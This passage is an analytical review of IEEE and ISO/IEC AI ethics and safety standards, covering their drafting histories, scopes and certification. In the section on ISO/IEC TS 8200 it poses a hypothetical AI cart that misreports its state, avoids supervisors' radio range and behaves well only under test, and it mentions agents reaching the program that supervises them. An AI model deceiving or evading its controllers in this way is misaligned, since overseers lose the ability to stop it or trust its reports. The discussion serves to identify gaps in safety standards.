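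Suppose a hypothetical care robot wakes its owner at three in the morning, and the owner presses a button or asks why. The answer "I woke you because the front door opened" would meet level 3, but an error code or a reference to page 40 of the manual would not. An assessor can stage ten such situations, ask for an explanation each time and compare the answers with the robot's internal log. The result is close to a yes or no, which is rare in a standard on ethics.

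The same robot could still be useless to an accident investigator a week later if it does not keep the log. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose simple data recorders showed what had gone wrong but not why. A maker can therefore score well for one audience and badly for another, and a buyer can see both scores.

The standard has two weaknesses. It provides the scale, but a regulator, buyer or maker has to decide which level a product needs. Its level 3 test also works best where the log contains a reason, as it does for a robot that follows explicit rules. A chatbot built on a neural network will readily produce a fluent explanation of its last answer, but the explanation may have little to do with what caused the answer, and an assessor has no simple record to check it against. In the Joint Research Centre's comparison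 with the AI Act, the draft did much better on record keeping than on transparency to users.

### Fail-safe design: IEEE 7009

P7009 deals more directly with physical safety than any other project in the series. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe state when something breaks, the way a lift's brakes grip the rails if the cable snaps. The request for the project, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), noted that machines that keep running after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment. It proposed giving developers, installers and operators clear technical criteria for ending a failed operation safely.

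The request also promised procedures for "measuring, testing, and certifying" how well a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong", with instructions for improving a poor result. A hypothetical delivery drone that falls when it loses its position signal might have been graded at the weak end. One that detects the loss, hovers and then lands on the nearest clear ground might have been graded near the strong end. A city could have required a minimum grade before allowing flights over streets.

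The published scope omits that promise. IEEE (2024) keeps the first and last sentences of the 2017 text almost word for word but drops the one between them, about measuring, testing, certifying and improving. The remaining text describes a "technical baseline of specific methodologies and tools" for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. The body of the standard may still describe tests, but the scope no longer commits the standard to providing a way for buyers to judge how good a given product's fail-safe is, and the scope sets no minimum that every product must reach.

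The public documents do not explain the change. One plausible reason is that the standard covers a wide range of products. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2022), a progress report by people involved in the project, works through one use case from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one, and a single scale would have had to make sense in both. The failures also vary. The report mentions wear in components, stress from the operating environment and a system's own inadequate model of its surroundings. Engineers have long experience of testing for wear, but a wrong model of the world is much harder to test for, because the tester has to think of situations the designer missed.

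The project's first chair was Danit Gal, then a scholar at Peking University, and Kenneth Wallace chaired it at the end. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace explains that the group drew on an evidence base from published literature, which it then released to the public. Few standards groups do this, but it is good practice because it lets outsiders check the basis for the requirements.

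In November 2024, four months after the original standard was published, IEEE authorised a follow-up, P7009.1, again with Wallace as chair. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, P7009.1 will define capabilities that help operators intervene when a system in use behaves anomalously. The new project shifts the focus from designing the product to running it, where many failures of learning systems appear.

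### Emulated empathy: IEEE 7014

P7014 deals with systems that detect, measure or respond to people's emotions and states of mind, such as a car that monitors whether its driver is angry or a companion app that sounds concerned. It is meant to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. The working group started in 2019. Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), a progress report by its members, lists 28 voting members and 85 interested participants as of 17 December 2020. That was about as many people as P7003 had attracted, but only a third of them could vote. Subgroups worked on use cases, rights, definitions, a toolkit for explaining ethical choices, and outreach.

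Some members thought that ethical questions about emotional technology have universal answers, which a group can find by stating the problem clearly enough. Others thought that right and wrong depend on local and social context. The group acknowledged that it had not reconciled these views. It kept working by starting from specific use cases and asking who gains or loses in each, agreeing on a dictionary of terms, and making room for dissent in the subgroups.

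Members broadly agreed that it was not their place to prescribe one set of ethics as correct in all circumstances. They also saw a danger that guidance too open to interpretation would "lack teeth" and that companies could use it for ethical whitewashing. As a compromise, they mixed normative requirements with tools for self-assessment.

Suppose a call centre wants software that detects when a customer is close to tears. One member of a standards group thinks this is always wrong without consent, and another thinks it depends on whether the centre sells insurance or answers a suicide helpline. They could not both accept a ban, but they could probably both accept a clause requiring the company to identify the people affected and explain its choice. A group that settles disagreements this way will tend to write duties to examine and document, as the group behind IEEE 7000 did, and leave the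 hardest decisions to the company.

Ben Bland chaired the group in 2021, and IEEE still lists him as chair for the published standard, which is free to read. A companion document, IEEE 7014.1, followed on 12 June 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It makes recommendations on emulated empathy in general-purpose AI systems that act as partners to people. The technology had changed a great deal since P7014 began, when few people had ever had a long emotional conversation with a machine.

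### Algorithmic bias: IEEE 7003

The bias project is the best documented by its own participants. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) describes the group a year into its work, when it had 78 participants, about a third each from universities, industry and civil society. Of those who gave a location, eleven were in the United States and six in the United Kingdom. The group complained of a strong bias towards North America and Western Europe.

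The draft addressed two kinds of bias. Bias is "unjustified" if a system treats people differently on criteria that serve no operational purpose, and "inappropriate" if the difference in treatment is legally or morally unacceptable where people use the system. For example, an online shop building a recommendation system would first consider which customers need special attention, such as people with impaired sight, then check that its test data represent them well enough and record why each criterion it uses is relevant.

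The group spent its first eight months recruiting members and discussing in monthly calls what the standard might cover, before assigning sections to authors. The standard appeared about seven and a half years after the start, under a different chair, Gerlinde Weger. IEEE says it centres on a "Bias Profile", which tracks intended and harmful bias over a system's life and resembles the Value Register in IEEE 7000. A company that keeps a careful profile conforms, and the standard sets no general limit on the size of differences between groups.

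### Nudging at IEEE and at ISO

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any of them, as when a canteen puts the fruit at eye level. AI can tailor nudges to each person. A shopping app can learn that one customer gives in to discounts late at night and another responds to low-stock warnings, and send each the message that works. Two standards bodies have taken up this subject.

| | IEEE P7008 | ISO/IEC 25029 |
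|---|---|---|
| Home | IEEE Robotics and Automation Society | SC 42, working group on trustworthiness, with JTC 21 in parallel |
| Who votes | Individuals | Countries |
| Start | June 2017 | April 2024 |
| Planned finish | August 2019 | April 2027 |
| Subject | Robots and AI systems that influence behaviour | Organisations' digital nudges that use AI |
| Latest known stage | Open project, August 2026 | Draft International Standard out for comment, summer 2026 |

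IEEE's 2017 project request, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defined nudges broadly as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. The standard was to list typical nudges, including ones nobody had built yet, and to support design in line with ethical and moral theories worldwide. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist in Paris, was the first chair, and the plan was for about 30 people to finish in just over two years.

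Sean Dougherty later took over as chair, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted* advertised for experts to join and announced an ethical framework based on human autonomy and on informed, uncoerced choice. In June 2026 the public description still had the 2017 wording. By August, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* no longer included the catalogue of nudges. It described processes for design, monitoring and evaluation, and required organisations to produce specific documents as evidence that they had taken steps to prevent harm. The new wording and the word "draft" in the title may mean that the group finally has a text it can put to a ballot.

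The ISO proposal was also ambitious at first. BSI, the British national body, asked for comments through a *New Work Item Proposal*, which described a standard that would support existing law and provide methods for third-party audits. The notice argued that AI nudges are too subtle and widespread for regulators to enforce the law easily. It also raised the question of how much remaining risk is acceptable before a company releases a system that uses them. It excluded nudges without AI, on the grounds that the designer of a fixed interface is directly responsible.

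Countries voted on this proposal a second time so that the European committee JTC 21 could develop the text in parallel. By the time the draft reached all national bodies, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* had a narrower scope: definitions, use cases, guidelines and requirements for responsible nudging "in alignment with existing AI standards". The scope no longer mentions support for legislation, third-party audits or acceptable risk. As with P7009, a later clause may still cover them, but a supplier or an auditor could not tell that from the scope.

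The ISO project is moving much faster than IEEE's P7008. In October 2024, SC 42 gave it 36 months, targeting 20 June 2026 for the Draft International Standard and April 2027 for publication (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)). It reached the draft stage on 10 April 2026, ten weeks early, and Germany took public comments until 7 September, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the draft passes, the project will have taken three years, a third of the time IEEE has already spent on P7008.

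Procedure explains some of this. An ISO proposal can start only if several countries promise experts, and the committee sets dates that it has to defend. P7008 started with a one-page scope and an estimate of how many people might come. But the ISO project also started seven years later, when chatbots had made the subject urgent and EU law had given companies a reason to want a standard, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of procedure. European adoption may matter most. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the text, their members have to publish it as a national standard, whereas P7008 would depend on companies choosing to use it.

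### Why some projects finished

People in standards work often credit a committed chair when a project succeeds, and the table gives this some support. Bland stayed with P7014 and finished in about five years. Doc Searls chaired P7012 to publication, though that took eight. P7003, P7008 and P7009 all changed chairs, and all three needed at least seven years. But the delays could have led to the changes, because a longer project has more time to lose its chair. IEEE 7000 also replaced its chair and still finished in five years, with Spiekermann, the vice-chair, responsible for the text throughout. Having one person responsible for the draft from start to finish seems to matter more than that person's title.

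Having an existing draft explains less than the story of IEEE 7000 suggests. That project started from a textbook and took 5.2 years from PAR to publication. P7001 started from little more than a principle and took exactly as long. Still, the lack of a draft hurt P7003, whose members spent most of their first year deciding what to write about.

Narrow scope does not reliably predict a faster finish either. P7012 has one of the narrowest subjects in the series, a reversal of the usual cookie banner. A person's software points to privacy agreements that the person would accept, the website picks one, and both sides sign and keep a record. IEEE (2026) excludes negotiation over the terms. P7012 still took longer than any other finished project, while P7001, which covers nearly every autonomous system, took three years less.

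Employer support is the hardest to judge, because IEEE seldom publishes who pays for people's time. Grants clearly helped some groups. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge money from British research councils, a Swedish foundation and the EU. Koene's work on P7003 was part of a publicly funded research project, but P7003 was still slow, so funding was not enough. Large companies are nearly absent from the committee that oversees P7011, P7012 and P7014. Its April 2026 member list (IEEE (2026)) has 20 voting members, six of them unaffiliated. Most of the rest come from universities, small consultancies and non-profit groups, and none comes from a major AI developer. Volunteers writing standards in the evenings will be slow and have little influence over whether the big firms adopt the result.

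A fifth factor, whether the members had to agree on a value judgement, fits the table better than these four. P7007 and P7008 are the clearest comparison, because the same IEEE society sponsored both and IEEE approved them four weeks apart in 2017. The P7007 group wrote definitions in formal logic, and IEEE (2021) published the standard after four and a half years. The P7008 group had to decide which kinds of manipulation are ethical, and its project is still open. The P7011 group has to decide what makes a news source trustworthy, and its project is also open, with an acting chair. The P7014 group finished after declining to choose between ethical theories, and the P7009 group finished after dropping its scale from weak to strong.

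The match is imperfect, and it is easy to find a pattern in fourteen projects after the fact. The main exception is P7004, IEEE's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance*. It was meant to provide only methods for handling children's data responsibly, much as P7002 did for personal data in general, but it is still unfinished after nine years.

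## ISO/IEC 42001: the AI management system standard

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation that makes, sells or uses AI should manage it. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks by which an organisation pursues its objectives. ISO 9001, on quality, is the best-known standard of this kind. IEEE 7000 has few known users, but some organisations adopted ISO/IEC 42001 quickly, partly because an industry that audits and certifies management systems already existed.

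### From advisory group to publication

The standard began inside SC 42. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), the committee used its October 2019 plenary in Tokyo to set up an advisory group, led by Jim MacFie of Canada, to study whether an AI management system standard was viable. ISO requires such a justification study for every new management system standard. The group's members represented their countries and were due to report in April 2020. By September, the NP ballot had passed and ISO/IEC 42001 was a project of the working group on foundational standards. The plan gives no vote count and mentions no earlier draft by a researcher or company, so the committee in effect both wrote and sponsored the proposal.

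The choice of a management system standard settled much of the content before drafting began. All such standards share a "harmonised structure", with the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions, and much of the same wording. ISO's rules also exclude test methods and performance limits for an organisation's products, so the text could not include a maximum error rate or a compulsory shutdown test. According to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), the committee started the project to give consumers confidence and to make third-party audits and certification possible.

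Canada had a strong position in the drafting. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists both the working group's convenor, Paul Cotton, and the project editor, Marta Janczarski, under Canada. Janczarski had advised Canadian innovators for the Standards Council of Canada, the national standards body, and had earlier worked on registering new medicines at GlaxoSmithKline, according to RegHorizon's *Marta Janczarski*. In 2023, NSAI, the Irish national body, said the project editor was a member of its own AI committee but did not name the person, so either Janczarski had changed committees or someone else had taken over.

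According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), an editor keeps the drafts moving towards a ballot and contributes to the text. SC 42's lists give each editor's country but not their employer, so they don't show which companies paid for the work.

More is known about the British participants. In *Helping AI grow with standards*, Gavin Jones, who manages AI standards at BSI, told Cooper that the working group had 17 British experts and more than 80 from other countries. He said a national committee of about 150 supported the British experts, with members from organisations including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Qualcomm, DLA Piper and two government bodies, as well as more than 40 smaller firms.

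Public comment on the Draft International Standard closed around the start of 2023, judging by a notice on the AI Standards Hub. ISO and IEC held the final vote from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023) and published the standard on 18 December, a little over four years after the Tokyo meeting. The fact that they held a final vote suggests that the working group made technical changes in 2023. ISO does not publish the comments or the group's earlier drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any safety clause became weaker during drafting.

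### Clauses, assessments and controls

The main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, fill twelve of the standard's 51 pages and follow the same order as in ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard on information security. The organisation decides which activities the system covers (clause 4), and its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (5). The organisation then assesses risks and sets objectives (6), provides staff and documentation (7), carries out the plans (8), audits itself (9), and corrects faults and their causes (10). A company certified for information security already does most of this, and auditors can check both systems together.

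The parts specific to AI are mainly the risk assessment, the impact assessment and the controls. For the risk assessment, ISO/IEC (2023) require the organisation to set its own criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", then identify its risks and judge them by those criteria. The standard defines risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which includes good effects as well as bad ones.

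The impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing an AI system's effects on people outside the organisation, whether individuals, groups or societies. DLA Piper notes that it includes foreseeable misuse, and that the organisation should repeat both assessments when a system changes significantly.

The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists controls on matters such as AI policy, staff roles, resources and impact assessment, and Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on putting them into practice. Both annexes are normative, but an organisation may leave out a control or design its own. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or excluded. DLA Piper expects that companies seeking a certificate will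 use Annex A as a checklist.

### One control at an imaginary company

The listed controls include a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's AI. Suppose a firm with 60 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment finds that the software could disadvantage people with career gaps, many of them mothers returning to work. The firm therefore sets a criterion that applicants with a gap must reach the interview list at least 60% as often as other applicants.

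In its statement of applicability, the firm includes the control on reporting concerns and explains that support staff often hear about unfair rankings first. It creates a mailbox, puts a product manager in charge, promises to answer within ten working days and keeps a log.

In March, a support worker reports that a customer's recruiters hardly ever see returning mothers. The manager finds that the software puts forward 40% of applicants without a career gap and 26% of those with one. The ratio, 65%, is above the firm's limit, so the manager replies on the eighth day that the risk is acceptable and closes the case. In the autumn, an auditor reads the log.

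| What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|
| There is no process for reporting concerns, and no reason for leaving it out | Nonconformity |
| The process exists, but the support team has never heard of it | Nonconformity |
| The manager answered after seven weeks | Nonconformity, because the firm had promised ten working days |
| The manager answered on time and applied the 60% criterion correctly | The firm conforms |
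| A competitor uses a criterion of 80% and would have had to change the software | Irrelevant to the audit |

A good auditor would ask how the firm arrived at 60% and whether anyone had thought about the applicants. But the standard contains no figure that would justify failing the firm. An audit also relies mainly on documents, interviews and samples. The auditor would not normally run the software, so they would probably miss an unreported, worse ratio at another customer.

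The rules also give firms an incentive to set lax limits for themselves, because strict limits make them easier to fault. If the firm had set its limit at 80% and then ignored the result, the auditor would have recorded a nonconformity.

If the management system covers only part of a company, "organisation" in the standard refers only to that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. A company can therefore obtain a certificate that covers one product and leaves out a riskier one, so anyone relying on a certificate needs to check its scope.

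### Why the standard sets no limits

Defenders of this design usually argue that it fits everyone. A hospital that buys software for reading scans, a bank and a company that trains large models could not all use the same error limit. The standard's introduction mentions the need to balance governance with innovation, and lets organisations combine the standard with other frameworks and their own experience. Jones defended this flexibility because it lets organisations select what is relevant to them. When the standard came out, SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, described it in ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) as a proven approach adapted to AI that makes certification possible and applies across many fields.

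Perhaps the best argument for the design is that it creates a written record. In the example, a court or regulator could later read that the manager knew about the 65% and accepted it. Without a management system, the complaint might have gone no further than a chat message that nobody kept. The standard also makes somebody responsible for each decision, which is useful even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

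As with IEEE 7000, the objection is that a certificate gives little information about how safe the product is. A buyer sees that the firm has risk criteria, but usually not what they are. DLA Piper argues that the duties on top management prevent companies from treating the standard as a box-ticking exercise. This seems optimistic, because managers can show commitment with a policy, a budget and the minutes of a yearly review. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal bans, but the standard itself does not impose those bans.

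The objection is more serious for some companies than for others. For most organisations that use AI in ordinary ways, a common limit would be hard to write and would prevent little harm. The few companies whose systems could cause serious harm on a large scale are similar enough for a standard to set some minimum tests, and outsiders bear much of the damage if these companies misjudge a risk. Yet such a company can decide that a dangerous capability is an acceptable risk, document the decision and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

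ISO would need another type of document for such minimum tests, and SC 42 has considered one. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists evaluation criteria and an evaluation method for trustworthy AI systems among the working group's ideas for future work.

### The market for certificates

Companies hire certification bodies to certify them, as ISO does not certify anyone itself. Accreditation bodies check that the certification bodies are competent. Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems, meant to show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001.

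Some large companies were certified before the dedicated rules for certifiers were published. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 for four of its services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025.

Several organisations that helped to make the standard now earn money from it:

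- **National bodies.** NSAI votes for Ireland in SC 42, and a member of its committee edited the text. NSAI now sells certification against it, and it has been preparing to become an official assessor under the EU AI Act as well. BSI, which votes for the United Kingdom, also belongs to a group that sells certification.
- **Accreditation bodies.** The Standards Council of Canada, which represented the country of the convenor and the 2022 editor, is also Canada's leading accreditation organisation, as SRI's *Discerning Signal from Noise* notes. ANSI, which runs SC 42's secretariat, owns an accreditation body too.
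- **Advisers.** DLA Piper had people on the British committee and sells advice on AI governance. Its article on the standard ends by offering to help clients influence the next ones.
- **ISO.** It charges 225 Swiss francs for the text and offers a 10% discount to buyers who take it together with ISO/IEC 27001 or with ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessments (ISO (2023)).

Some of the people who decided that AI needed a certifiable standard came from organisations that would sell the certificates. This does not prove that anybody weakened the text for profit. Certification was the declared purpose from the start, and many of the countries that could vote have no large certification business. Consumer and trade union organisations could already comment as liaisons in 2020, but it would have been useful to hear more from people with no stake in the decision.

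Large companies also gain more than small ones. A cloud provider with a compliance department and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can extend its existing management system to cover AI, while a small firm has to build one. Blais's *ISO/IEC 42001 SME guidance* lists the questions small firms face, including which skills they need and whether they have to be certified. In April 2024, SC 42 backed a handbook for these firms. Customers benefit too, since a certificate can replace part of the questionnaire they would otherwise send to each supplier.

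### Adoption in Europe

The draft European version went out for national comment on 20 November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, and CEN approved it less than four months later, on 13 March 2026. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, uses the 2023 text "without any modification". National bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt it.

European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give companies that follow the standard a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Only standards cited in the Official Journal give that presumption, according to the shop page for the Irish edition, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). In January 2024, DLA Piper had expected adoption to make ISO/IEC 42001 a harmonised standard that would give the presumption. Following the standard is also not enough to satisfy the Act, which sets requirements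 for AI products as well as for the companies behind them.

### Has it changed what companies do?

There is very little public evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 has changed how products work. Companies usually announce a certificate by describing their procedures. For example, Security Sales & Integration's *ISO 42001 Certification for Ethical and Responsible AI Development* lists risk checks, impact reviews and data controls, and notes that i-PRO, a maker of security cameras, holds a certificate. A buyer can learn from the article what the management system covers, but not whether any camera works differently because of it.

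Comparing companies with and without certificates would not settle the question either. Companies that already manage their risks well pass audits most easily, so they would probably have fewer incidents even if certification had no effect. Better evidence would come from comparing the same company before and after certification, or from counting the AI systems that companies changed, delayed or withdrew because of an impact assessment.

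Certifiers have some of this information, since they record every nonconformity and how the company corrected it. Audit reports normally stay confidential, but certifiers could publish totals without naming clients. If most nonconformities were about missing signatures and outdated documents, the critics would have a much stronger case.

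## ISO/IEC TS 8200: a standard on keeping AI systems controllable

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, is a 34-page Technical Specification on how someone can step in while an AI system is running, take over from it and hand control back. SC 42 dealt with this engineering side in a separate project from ISO/IEC 42001, which contains no shutdown test.

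### Who proposed it

SC 42 approved the project on 11 August 2021 and gave it to the working group on trustworthiness, with Xiaoqi Cao of China as editor, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). BSI posted the proposal for comment in the UK under the standard's present title, without naming the proposer in its notice.

China most likely proposed TS 8200, since whoever proposes an ISO project also nominates its leader. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*, a page from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists TS 8200 among a Chinese national working group's ongoing work. Two other ISO/IEC projects on that list, on classification performance and data quality, also had a Chinese editor or co-editor. But the formal request may have come from the committee. In October 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 launched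 several ballots on the recommendation of its working groups, each with an editor already chosen. IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists a Xiaoqi Cao from Huawei, who is probably the same Cao.

SC 42, which had 33 P-members at the time, has not published the vote. The ballot document was already called "NP TS 8200", so the committee planned a Technical Specification from the start rather than falling back on one after a failed vote. As a Technical Specification, the finished draft never had to pass a vote of all ISO and IEC members.

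The AI Standards Hub dates the draft to 29 October 2023. ISO published the standard on 10 April 2024, two years and eight months after approval and four months before the deadline in the iTeh Standards catalogue. That was quick for this working group, whose specification on explainability had started six months before this one and was still unpublished in October 2024, after a nine-month extension (Filip, 2024, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*).

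### What changed between proposal and publication

The proposal argued that AI systems, especially those built on neural networks, can behave unpredictably because nobody can fully explain them. It concluded that someone outside the system must be able to intervene, since this puts users at risk. The published introduction makes the same argument in different words.

| Point | Proposal | Published introduction |
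|---|---|---|
| When harm is possible | A system may take wrong decisions without outside intervention | A system may take any decisions without outside intervention |
| Purpose of control | Systems behave "as intended and within functional safety limits" | No such phrase |
| Where control can change hands | Designers "should" consider the exact points | Designers "can" consider them |
| Whether a transfer works | "Needs to be tested" | "Can be tested" |
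| Who is protected | End-users | Users and other persons |

Three of the five changes weaken the text, but they are poor evidence that anyone weakened the standard itself. ISO's drafting rules keep requirements out of introductions, and a proposal uses stronger language because it has to persuade countries to vote for it. The other two changes broaden the text. The last of them came very late, as the draft from late 2023 still mentioned only safety "for users". That draft has the same clause headings as the published standard, so the final vote changed little else. Any softening of the requirements would have happened in the unpublished drafts of the previous two years.

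### States, control points and transfers

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The controller is an "authorized human or another external agent", and the introduction explicitly leaves open who or what is in charge. An AI system supervised entirely by another AI system could therefore count as controllable.

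An AI system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

A state is a stage of operation, such as "parked" or "driving". ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that designers choose states that mean something for the task, last long enough to test, can be observed (for example through logs), and can be entered by a defined operation. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe.

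Controllers act on a system through its control points, such as a switch, a software function or a signal receiver. A controller's span of control is the set of control points it can use for a particular purpose. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation. The transfer determines only which controller's instructions take effect, and any instructions come afterwards.

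### Taking over a warehouse cart

ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems joined together, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. In a self-driving warehouse cart, for example, AI software could choose the route and speed, while a separate handover unit could apply the brakes and determine whose instructions the cart obeys.

The cart has three control points: steering, speed and a lifting platform. A supervisor with a remote control sees the cart heading for a spill and wants to take over the steering and speed, but not the platform.

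| Step | What happens | State | Who controls steering and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cart follows its route | Driving itself | AI software |
| 2 | The supervisor presses "take over" and the handover unit brakes | Stopping | Handover unit |
| 3 | The AI software releases steering and speed | Stopped, waiting | Nobody |
| 4 | The remote takes over both and shows a green light | Stopped, on remote | Supervisor |
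| 5 | The supervisor steers around the spill and stops | Driving on remote | Supervisor |
| 6 | The supervisor presses "give back" and the AI software confirms that it has located the cart | Driving itself | AI software |

Step 3 is risky because nobody has control, and it is harmless here only because the cart is standing still. If the radio fails at that point, the supervisor cannot tell whether the remote has taken over, and without a rule for this the cart is in an uncertain and therefore unsafe state. One solution is to keep the cart still until exactly one controller has confirmed that it has control. A good model for a handover is the "atomic operation" in ISO/IEC's list of terms, which is guaranteed to happen completely or not at all.

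A correct transfer can still come too late. If the handover unit needs half a second to react, the cart covers one metre before it brakes, and braking at one metre per second squared takes another two metres. If the spill is 2.5 metres away when the supervisor presses the button, the cart will run into it even though every step works as designed.

Control also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define as the resources spent plus any effects on the surroundings. While this cart waits, others queue behind it, and if it stops in front of a fire exit, it creates a new danger.

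### How to test it

The last clause of the standard covers verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job in practice. Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. In a functional test of the cart, testers would press "take over" in every state, including while the platform is moving, and check that exactly one controller is in charge afterwards. They would also cut the radio at each step. In a non-functional test, they would check whether a fully loaded cart still stops within three metres.

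Validation would test whether a real supervisor on a noisy shift can use the remote in time. If the supervisor needs a second and a half to notice the spill and find the button, the cart travels another three metres. Validation can also be retrospective, using records from carts already in service. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

The introduction describes the document as mainly guidance. The part headed "requirements" fills less than two pages, and some of it applies to systems that keep learning while in use.

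### A machine that accepts commands

The concept in ISO/IEC TS 8200 closest to loss of control is the "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions. The standard's examples of causes are interrupted communication, limited resources, security and "system defection". The last probably means a defect, although "defection" literally means switching sides.

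Suppose the cart's AI software was trained with rewards for fast deliveries. It could learn to report "stopping" while still moving, or to choose aisles with poor radio reception because supervisors seldom interrupt it there. The cart does not clearly fit the definition of "out of control", because it can still receive and carry out instructions, even though it doesn't always do so. It would fail the two conditions for controllability, but tests would not reveal this if it behaved well whenever it was tested. Nothing in the scope, definitions or clause headings covers systems that misreport their state, avoid their controller or behave differently under test.

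In defence of the standard, most machines don't do this, and the standard was written for hospitals and factories as well as AI laboratories. Dividing the system into two parts also gives some protection. If the handover unit can cut power to the motor, it doesn't matter what the AI software has learned, as long as the software cannot interfere with the unit. That is easy to ensure in a cart but much harder with an AI agent that can edit files and run commands on a computer, because the agent may be able to reach the program that supervises it.

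### What a developer of AI agents could use

For an agent that carries out tasks with software and websites, a developer could start by listing its states, such as reading, waiting for approval, changing data and paused. These states would have to come from the software around the AI model, since nobody can reliably tell from the model's parameters what it is about to do. The control points could be the agent's permission to use each tool, its passwords, its network connection and the running program. A supervisor could then withdraw the agent's permission to make payments without changing its other access.

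The idea that control has downsides is especially useful here. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and somebody stops it after 6,000. Both databases are now incomplete, so stopping the agent has not left the system in a safe state. The developer could divide the work into batches that either finish or are undone, let the pause button take effect between batches, and add an emergency stop for cases where waiting would be worse. Whoever takes over also needs a record of what the agent has already done. If the agent can start other agents, the stop button has to stop those too.

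To protect against evasion, the developer would also have to keep the control software out of the agent's reach, compare the states the agent reports with independent logs, and test the controls on agents deliberately trained to get around them. A developer who followed only TS 8200 could have a well-documented stop button without knowing whether it would work against an agent that tries to avoid being stopped.

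### Adoption and successors

TS 8200 has had little visible effect on law or company practice so far. SIS, Sweden's national standards body, sells an identical Swedish edition. Canada has also adopted the text, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. National adoption makes a standard easier to buy and cite, but doesn't show that anyone applies it. In July 2026 ISO still listed the first edition, with no revision under way, although SC 42 had re-appointed Cao as editor in October 2024.

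The main successor to TS 8200 is ISO/IEC 42105, guidance on human oversight of AI systems. SC 42 approved the project in August 2023, before TS 8200 was published, and appointed Takashi Egawa of Japan as editor. Filip, who convenes the trustworthiness group, described the approach as controllability plus a human, with the terms and technical basis coming from TS 8200. ISO/IEC 42105 therefore addresses what happens when the controller has to be a person, which TS 8200 leaves open. The plan was to publish it in March 2026, or by 20 August at the latest.

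A second project, on how organisations should manage human oversight, needed more work in October 2024, so the group did not yet put it to a ballot. One problem Filip listed was the overlap in concepts with a standard on teamwork between people and machines that another working group was preparing. Filip also wanted standards with verifiable requirements that could support regulation. ISO/IEC 42105 is unlikely to provide them because it is also guidance, although its drafters were keeping track of regional laws.

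## ISO/IEC TS 25568: China's proposal for a guide to generative AI risks

ISO/IEC TS 25568 is a planned guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which also wrote ISO/IEC TS 8200, has been drafting it since 2025. The first known proposal form dates from 8 April 2024, two days before ISO published TS 8200. The accompanying outline covers the danger that a model may behave differently when nobody supervises it, which TS 8200 does not cover.

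Outsiders seldom see how an ISO project begins, but two versions of this project's proposal form and an early outline are on the website of BIS, the Indian national body. They show who wanted the project and what safety text it started with. The later drafts are not public.

### From China's form to SC 42's ballot

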